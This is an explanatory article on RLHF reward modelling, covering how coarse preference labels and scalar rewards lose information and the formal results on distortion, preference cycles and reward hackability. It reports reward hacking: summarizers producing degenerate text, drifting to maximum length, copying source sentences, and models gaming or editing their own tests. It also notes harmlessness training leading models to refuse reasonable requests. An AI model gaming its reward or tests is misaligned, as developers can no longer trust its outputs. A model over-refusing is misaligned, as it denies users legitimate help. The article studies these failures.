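# Coarse preference labels and single-number rewards: their effect on preference fidelity, reward hacking and the alignment tax

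## How human judgments become a training score

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it doesn't favor a helpful, true or safe answer over one that only resembles the training text. Developers therefore add a second stage, alignment training, which relies heavily on human judgment. People read the model's responses and record which ones they prefer, and an optimizer then adjusts the model to produce more responses of the preferred kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied an early form of it to summarization and to continuing a text in a given style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it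 to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

A person comparing two responses weighs accuracy, relevance, tone, safety and whatever else the request calls for. Optimization requires a quantity to increase, and in most pipelines this is a scalar reward, a single number representing a response's overall quality. Converting human judgments into that number takes several steps, which discard different kinds of information.

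### From a comparison to a reward model

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so nine responses yield 36. Each comparison is a preference label, a record that response $y_w$ beat response $y_l$ for prompt $x$. When the contractors evaluated model outputs, they also gave an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response made things up or gave harmful advice, but the formula that trains the reward model uses only which response won each comparison.

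Researchers used coarse labels for a practical reason. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. Comparisons are still noisy, since InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

People cannot score the very large number of responses that training consumes, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that learns from the preference labels and then scores new responses in people's place. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers with the labels, most pipelines assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the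 two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model $r_\phi$ means choosing its parameters $\phi$ so that the recorded choices look as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

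Training the reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to that prompt changes nothing. A reward of 4 therefore has meaning only relative to the rewards of those other responses. A single label also doesn't show how strongly the labeler preferred one response, although the reward model can recover some of this from how often labelers agree. If they choose one kind of response over another 95 times in 100, training will push the two scores about 3 apart. This works to the extent that people disagree more when the difference in quality is small.

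### Training the policy on the score

The language model in training now becomes the policy, $\pi_\theta$, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The standard objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

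KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text. Ziegler and colleagues explained that the penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid and also preserves some variety in the output.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of several algorithms for optimizing this objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In language-model training, each action is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. PPO estimates each action's "advantage", meaning how much better things went than expected, then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. Repeated updates on the same batch of samples can ruin a policy, so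 PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. In language-model training, another network about as large as the policy usually estimates the expected outcome.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that extra network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), scores them all, and sets the advantage of response $i$ to

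$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the basic version, every token of the response receives this same value. The division also biases training toward prompts whose responses vary little in reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods. The extreme case is a group of two, where any reward gap, whether 0.01 or 10, produces advantages of $-1$ and $+1$.

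Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the KL-penalized objective: its best possible policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy,

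$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where the rescaling term $Z(x)$ is intractable to compute but identical for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so the term cancels. Let $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stand for how much likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model does, on a log scale. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on the labels:

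$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Each response still has a single-number reward, but it is implicit in the policy.

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. Researchers like it because they can easily increase the amount of optimization by raising $n$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting distance from the original policy as $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 at $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 at $n = 60{,}000$.

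### What disappears along the way

Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a coffee machine, and a judge scores each of two answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria.

| | Accuracy | Relevance | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

Answer A is correct throughout but omits the rinsing, while Answer B covers every step but gives the wrong dose of descaler. Adding the scores hides this contrast, since an answer with three 4s would also total 12. The sum also treats one point of completeness as worth the same as one point of accuracy. Doubling the weight on accuracy reverses the order, giving A 16 and B 15.

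If the judgment is reduced further, to "B is better", it no longer shows whether B led by one point or twelve, or whether both answers were good or both poor. Training on this label makes everything in B more likely, including the wrong dose. A reward model might still learn that accuracy matters if many other pairs differ mainly in accuracy, but this pair pushes it in the opposite direction.

The granularity of a label is how much of such detail it keeps, and it varies along three axes:

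- the number of criteria, from one overall verdict to separate scores for accuracy, tone, safety and so on;
- the size of the text unit, from the whole response down to a sentence, a reasoning step or a single token;
- the resolution of the scale, from a bare "better" to a seven-point rating or finer.

Terminology varies across papers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) uses "judgment granularity" only for the unit of text being judged and calls the number of criteria "objective dimensionality". The text unit, the number of criteria and the rating scale can vary independently. Marking each step of a mathematical solution right or wrong divides the text finely but uses one criterion and a two-point scale. A 1-to-7 rating of overall quality has a finer scale but applies one criterion to the whole response. An experiment that refines one of these axes is therefore weak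 evidence about the others.

Detail can also be lost in the label, the reward model or the optimizer's objective, and a method may keep it at one stage and discard it at the next. Rubrics are the clearest current example. A rubric, in the notation of *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), is a set of criteria $c_k$ with weights $w_k$, where each criterion is a checkable statement about the response, such as that it cites the correct theorem. A judge, typically another language model, returns a verdict on every criterion, so the judgment is detailed. But GRPO needs one number per response, which is usually the points earned divided by the points available. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues pointed out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) that different patterns of verdicts can then receive the same reward. With three equally weighted criteria, a response that meets only the first and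 a response that meets only the third both score one third.

Their remedy, borrowed from exam scoring, estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad, then finds the quality level that best explains the pattern of verdicts. This can break ties between equal point totals, but GRPO still receives a single number. The method also assumes that all criteria indicate one underlying quality, which is doubtful for the coffee-machine answers, where accuracy and completeness conflict.

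Detail about individual parts of a response can be kept further into training. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant of GRPO in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and the advantage of a token is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. The optimizer therefore receives information about where an error is, but on only one criterion. Detail missing from the labels cannot be recovered later, however. Song notes that token-level training on labels that only compare whole responses is ill-posed without further approximations.

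### Reward hacking

The score that training optimizes is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without advancing the intended goal, or while setting it back. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives an example. The researchers trained summarization policies against a reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and past a certain point people judged the summaries to be worse. One summary of a post by a man wondering whether 28 was too old for gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and then became abusive.

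Other cases are harder to classify as reward hacking. The labelers on that project tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policy drifted to the maximum length allowed. Controlling for length cut the rate at which people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries from 70% to 65%, so length accounted for less than half of the gain. Whether the drift counts as hacking depends on why the labelers liked length. If they valued coverage, the policy partly gave them what they wanted, but their reasons can't be recovered from labels that record only which summary won. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in the labels themselves. Their summarizers copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Even a reward model that reproduced those labels perfectly would have rewarded copying.

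To measure the effect cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the more trusted measure of quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized against the proxies. The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, a pattern known as over-optimization. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty).

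The gold reward in this setup was a single number, so there were no separate criteria for the labels to drop. The labels did drop the margins, and the proxies learned from limited data, which together were enough to produce over-optimization. Reward hacking can therefore happen even when no criteria are lost, though losing them may well make it worse.

The term "reward hacking" also covers more than exploiting a reward model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes this from gaming visible software tests, from tampering with the environment in which a program runs, and from neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against combining them into one rate. Richer preference labels are most relevant to exploited reward models and unmeasured qualities. It is much less clear what they could do about a model that edits its own tests.

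### Two meanings of the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss in other performance that alignment training causes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raised the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, but its results were mixed. On two Python coding tests, a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior lowered small models' scores and raised larger models' scores. Later work uses the term for two distinct losses.

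Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the model had before alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as a subtraction,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after it. Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" in this sense when InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. They greatly reduced the damage by mixing ordinary next-word training back into the PPO updates, and they did so with the same kind of preference labels and the same scalar reward.

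Trade-off loss is a decline in performance on one alignment goal caused by training for another, as when a model trained hard for harmlessness starts refusing reasonable requests. It can begin in the reward model, before any policy is trained. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness alone, on harmlessness alone and on both together, and concluded that joint training creates tension between the two goals inside the reward model.

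### The claim under test

In a survey of how developers construct alignment data, Song argues that standard pipelines encode preferences as a single reward or a binary label, which obscures context-dependent trade-offs when goals conflict. According to Song, this leads to the alignment tax, because optimizing a unified reward "favors easily optimizable sub-objectives over others", and to reward hacking, because a policy can find shortcuts that inflate the score without improving alignment. Song also argues that the granularity and dimensionality of judgments determine "preference fidelity", roughly how faithfully the training signal reflects what people prefer.

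The wording combines a single reward with a binary label, but these lose information at different stages, and a pipeline can have either without the other. Song's examples of the alignment tax, helpfulness against harmlessness and completeness against conciseness, are losses from trade-offs, so even if the argument holds for them, it does not necessarily extend to forgetting.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) goes further than Song and calls scalar rewards "structurally inadequate" for modern training. In another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis", in which reducing many-sided human goals to a simple score creates blind spots. In their account, compression is one of three forces behind reward hacking, along with the strength of the optimization and the way policies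 and evaluators adapt to each other during training, so a richer score would address only part of the problem.

There is also some evidence that coarse labels lose relatively little information. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyzed HelpSteer3, a dataset that pairs preferences with scores and written comments, and measured how much each form of feedback helps to recover the annotators' aggregated preference. Binary choices already carried most of the information, and scores and comments added only modestly. However, the analysis targeted overall preference, which is what binary choices record best. A label can identify the preferred answer nearly every time without recording details such as the dose of descaler.

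## What one label or one number can represent: theoretical results

Collecting more labels averages out careless mistakes, but some information stays missing no matter how many are collected. Proofs can isolate this missing information by assuming unlimited data and a perfectly fitted reward model. They also help show whether a loss comes from the label, the reward model or the objective.

### How much better one response is

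A binary label carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If 95% of people choose the same response, one more person's choice carries about 0.29 bits. In the coffee-machine example, the judge scored two answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Those six scores could carry up to about 14 bits, but real scores would carry much less because they are noisy and scores on different criteria tend to be correlated.

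With binary labels, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the strength of a preference only from how often people disagree. If $\Delta u$ is the true difference in quality and $\kappa$ measures how consistently people choose the better response, they choose it with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta u)$, so the labels determine only the product $\kappa\,\Delta u$. A difference of 3 judged by careless people ($\kappa = 1$) and a difference of 0.5 judged by careful ones ($\kappa = 6$) both produce 95% agreement. Standard reward models treat $\kappa$ as constant, so they score a difference that is easy to spot as if it were a large one.

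Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two corrections that nearly everyone would choose, one removing an obvious spelling error and the other removing dangerous medical advice. A Bradley–Terry model fits both in the same way. If all $n$ people choose the corrected version, the probability of the data is $\sigma(\Delta r)^n$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the scores of the corrected and uncorrected versions. This probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so the labels put no upper limit on the gap. Regularization or the length of training determines the size of the gap, and those are the same for the spelling error and the medical advice.

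Near-unanimity is only slightly more informative. A gap of 4.6 means one dissenter in 100 and a gap of 6.9 means one in 1,000, but a batch of 100 comparisons would still be unanimous 37% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. The reward model therefore has to estimate these frequencies from similar pairs.

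The strength of a preference matters because, in practice, training improves some responses at the expense of others. If the policy could give the best response to every prompt, the order of the responses would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss, although the average loss fell. Suppose model A fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B makes improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is better overall by 99.6 units. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm limited to binary comparisons of responses can find the most preferred model for every possible preference and every possible set of achievable models. Their theorem concerns a single coherent set of preferences, the developer's, so the problem arises even without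 disagreement between people.

Yes-or-no answers could reveal strength if the questions involved gambles. Under standard expected-utility theory, someone who is indifferent between a certain fix for the typo and a 1-in-500 chance of fixing the medical error values the medical fix 500 times as much. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers directly how much they would pay for each improvement. They collected over 25,000 such judgments, and the labelers reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary choices. The payments were hypothetical, and the first model had the advantage of being trained on the quantity it was tested on. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that binary choices already contain the strength of preferences.

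### One score for a mixed population

Reward models usually pool labels from many people without recording who gave which. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students.

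Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while 20% have low incomes and gain 20 units. Including the information raises average utility by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the fitted reward for leaving it out is higher by $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If the low-income users gained only 2 units, including the information would lower average utility by 0.4 units, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify which response has the higher average utility.

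They also worked out what a reward model learns instead. Suppose all pairs of responses appear equally often, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The fitted scores must correctly predict each response's total number of wins, but need not predict its result against each opponent. Because the left side increases with $r(a)$, a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score. Ranking candidates by average win rate is a long-established voting rule called the Borda count.

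The rule has odd consequences, for example when 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Response B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| Response C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

The reward model ranks B highest even though a majority prefers A to B. If developers drop C from the dataset, A ranks highest, so the order of two responses can depend on a third that nobody ranks first. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 49% and A would rank highest.

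The Borda count can still be a reasonable rule. In the example, B is everyone's first or second choice and may well have the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as average utility when people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response. When the patterns differ, the Borda count tends to give extreme preferences too little weight, as it did with the low-income students. The researchers add that catering instead to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

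Hidden context can be the criterion behind a label as well as the identity of the person who gave it. If some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful, and the reward model is not told which is which, the labels in effect act as votes for two conflicting criteria. This conflict can be partly detected from the binary labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a model that gives each response a range of possible scores, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the response itself. The share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels and 0.77 on harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the two sets combined.

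### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a size on the damage. They define the distortion of an alignment method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model with consistency $\kappa$. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

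$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

The proof relies on a population whose labels give no information about which response is better. Suppose 19% of people give response $a$ a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 81% give $a$ a utility of 0 and everything else 0.1. With $\kappa = 4.6$, the 19% choose $a$ 99% of the time and the 81% choose against it 61% of the time, so $a$ wins 50% of comparisons overall. All the other responses also tie with one another. Even infinitely many labels therefore can't distinguish $a$ from the other responses, although its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, so a preference one-tenth as strong moves a person's choices almost a quarter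 as far from 50–50.

The bound gets worse as $\kappa$ grows, because people follow their preferences more reliably and the inconsistency that revealed the strength of those preferences disappears. The bound also depends on how little the dataset records about each person. With two or more comparisons per person, a sufficiently elaborate method could in principle find $a$ by linking answers from the same person. Gölz and colleagues showed that the bound still applies to RLHF, which ignores those links.

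RLHF also adds avoidable losses. With no limit on how far the policy may move, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to $\kappa$, about twice as fast as the unavoidable part. Under a KL limit it can grow exponentially. In the construction that proves this, people mostly compare two responses, $a$ and $b$, with a popular third response $c$ and rarely with each other. A large majority prefers $a$ to $b$, but a tiny minority loves $b$, so $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does and gets a higher score. The starting policy almost never produces $c$, and the KL limit prevents training from making $c$ much more likely. That leaves $a$ and $b$, and the trained policy favors $b$ because of its higher score.

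Nash learning from human feedback uses the same labels without fitting a score to each response. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion matches the unavoidable bound, with or without the KL limit. At $\kappa = 4.6$, the labels alone can therefore cause a distortion of 2.34, and any distortion beyond that comes from fitting a single score to each response. These distortion figures are worst cases. The exponential distortion of RLHF requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the starting policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

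Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which half of users have utilities of 1 and 0 for two responses and the other half have 0 and 1. Any fixed mixture of the responses gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user their favorite achieves 1. Their method still used binary labels, but it adapted the policy to known groups of users. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, where training used one simulated comparison per person, it reduced the distortion for the worst-served group to 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

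### Preferences that form a cycle

A single score also cannot represent a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A, because it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. Such cycles can arise from reasonable judgments. Suppose accuracy ranks three responses A, B, C, relevance ranks them B, C, A, and tone ranks them C, A, B. A judge who prefers whichever response wins on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by two criteria to one. Three people with those rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

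Binary labels can record the preference cycle, but a Bradley–Terry reward model cannot represent it. All three responses have the same average win rate, so the model gives them the same score and predicts that each has a 50% chance of beating either of the others.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaced the single score with a vector. In the simplest version, each response $i$ becomes a point $(x_i, y_i)$ in a plane, and the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

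$$s(i \succ j) = x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign. For points at distance 1 from the origin, the formula equals the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. Placing every response on the line $y = 1$ reduces the formula to $x_i - x_j$, which is Bradley–Terry with $x$ as the score. With enough dimensions, such vectors can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of responses.

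Zhang and colleagues tested the vector model on artificial preference cycles, made by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with between 50% and 63% for Bradley–Terry reward models. This shows that the vector model can represent cycles, but not how common they are in real preferences. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the vector model led by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and by 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The ability to represent cycles may explain little of that lead, since the extra dimensions could help in other ways.

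When preferences are cyclic, no response is best. In the example, Nash learning would train a policy to give each of the three responses a third of the time.

### What weighted sums cannot select

Scoring each criterion separately avoids many of these problems, but developers then usually combine the scores into a weighted sum. Suppose three responses have scores on accuracy and completeness of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on completeness, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the balanced response never has the highest total, even though neither of the others beats it on both criteria. If its scores were both 0.55, it would win for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

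A language model can also randomize between responses. A policy that gives each extreme response half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced response on both criteria. But the weighted sum never scores this mixture above both extremes. With equal weights, the two extremes and every mixture of them tie, and with any other weights one extreme scores highest. A KL penalty does spread probability across the responses. For example, with equal weights, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a starting policy that gives the three responses equally often, the trained policy would give each extreme 38% of the time and the balanced response 23%.

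If only the averages matter, the mixture is better and the reply works. The reply fails whenever each response has to be acceptable by itself. For example, someone who asks how to descale a coffee machine receives one answer. Half of the users would get an accurate answer that covered nothing useful, the other half would get a complete answer that was wrong, and the average would help neither group.

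A developer who wants balance can score each response by its weaker criterion. The scores are then 0, 0 and 0.45, so the balanced response wins, and the random mixture scores 0 every time. This score is still a single number, so the limit applies to weighted sums, not to scalar rewards in general.

### When one number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case for scalar rewards. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing a reward in a rich environment. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From that reward it learned openings, tactics and when to play safe. A one-bit signal was enough because winning was the whole goal and the system could play as many games as it needed. A label saying that one answer is better than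 another does not capture everything people want from an answer.

Silver and colleagues also noted that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, attitudes to risk and human feedback. They distinguished their proposal, which is about how abilities arise, from the older "reward hypothesis" that a scalar reward can represent any goal. The reward hypothesis is the one that matters for preference fidelity.

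Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums exclude some good compromises, as in the example above, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority, such as safety first and helpfulness only to break ties. The second claim is true on continuous scales, but with whole-number scores from 1 to 5, five times the safety score plus the helpfulness score gives exactly that order, because losing one point of safety outweighs any possible gain in helpfulness. They also argued, more practically, that a system that keeps its rewards separate can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has only received the total has no basis for doing so.

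Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, established exactly when the hypothesis holds. A scalar reward can represent a set of preferences over outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

- Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference. Someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be weighed against each other violates this.
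- Transitivity: there are no cycles.
- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Strict priorities violate this.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two sequences of events multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

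Temporal indifference matters when rewards arrive step by step and add up. It explains one of the counterexamples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), in which an agent may take either action in each of two situations but must take a different action in each. No reward based only on the current situation and action can express that rule. The other four conditions are enough for a score given to a whole response.

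Limits on averages are a realistic case in which the conditions fail. Suppose a developer requires average accuracy of at least 0.5 and otherwise wants as much completeness as possible. An even mixture of the (1, 0) and (0, 1) responses meets the requirement and is better than always giving (1, 0), so a scalar reward would have to be higher for (0, 1) than for (1, 0). If half of each policy's output is then replaced with (0, 1), the mixture's accuracy drops to 0.25, which breaks the requirement, while the policy that always gave (1, 0) still meets it at 0.5. The preference reverses, so the reward would have to be higher for (1, 0), and no scalar reward can satisfy both conditions. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that limits on averages can violate independence. A scalar reward can represent a minimum standard for each individual response by being low for any response that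 falls short.

One number is therefore enough to represent a developer's preferences if they are coherent, however many criteria they depend on. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that anyone can recover it from the labels. Preferences pooled from many people may not be coherent.

A scalar objective and an uninformative label are different problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. Whitfill and Slocum kept the scalar objective and changed only the labels, from binary choices to amounts of money. They proved that maximizing the average of a reward fitted to those amounts finds the most preferred model, given enough data to cover every prompt and response. Gölz and colleagues showed that with one binary comparison per person, no training objective, scalar or not, can avoid the distortion that the labels cause. In the coffee-machine example, a single score with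 a heavy penalty for a wrong dose would work if someone had recorded that the dose was wrong.

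## Why an incomplete score invites exploitation: theoretical results

An incomplete score causes harm only when an optimizer can raise the score by sacrificing something it leaves out. Theoretical arguments about reward hacking therefore combine a claim about the score with assumptions about the optimizer. Several of these arguments assume that optimization continues indefinitely, although ordinary training ends.

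### When a higher proxy can mean a worse policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that policy $\pi$ earns under a proxy reward and under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

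A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if the policies under consideration include a pair, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all worth 1 point. A proxy that ignores only the kitchen is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting clean rooms gives an unhackable proxy, but if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the first two rooms (worth 2.5 together) above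 the third alone (worth 3). The criteria in a yes-or-no rubric are like the rooms, so a developer can safely drop some of them if together they matter no more than any one of those that remain.

That tolerance disappears once policies can randomize, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can vary even slightly in every direction, two rewards are unhackable only when one of them is constant or when both rank all policies identically. For example, suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that gives the third response 45% of the time and the first 55% of the time averages 1.35 on the true reward and 0.9 on the proxy. Switching to a policy that always gives the second response, which scores 1 on both, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

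The proxy avoids this only if it reproduces every margin, up to one common scale. Binary labels don't ensure that, so losing the margins is enough to make a reward hackable, even if the labelers considered every criterion.

In the same example, the proxy is hackable even though the policy that maximizes it always gives the third response, which is also the best one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition even counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward that training would be very unlikely to find. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which won't learn to solve climate change.

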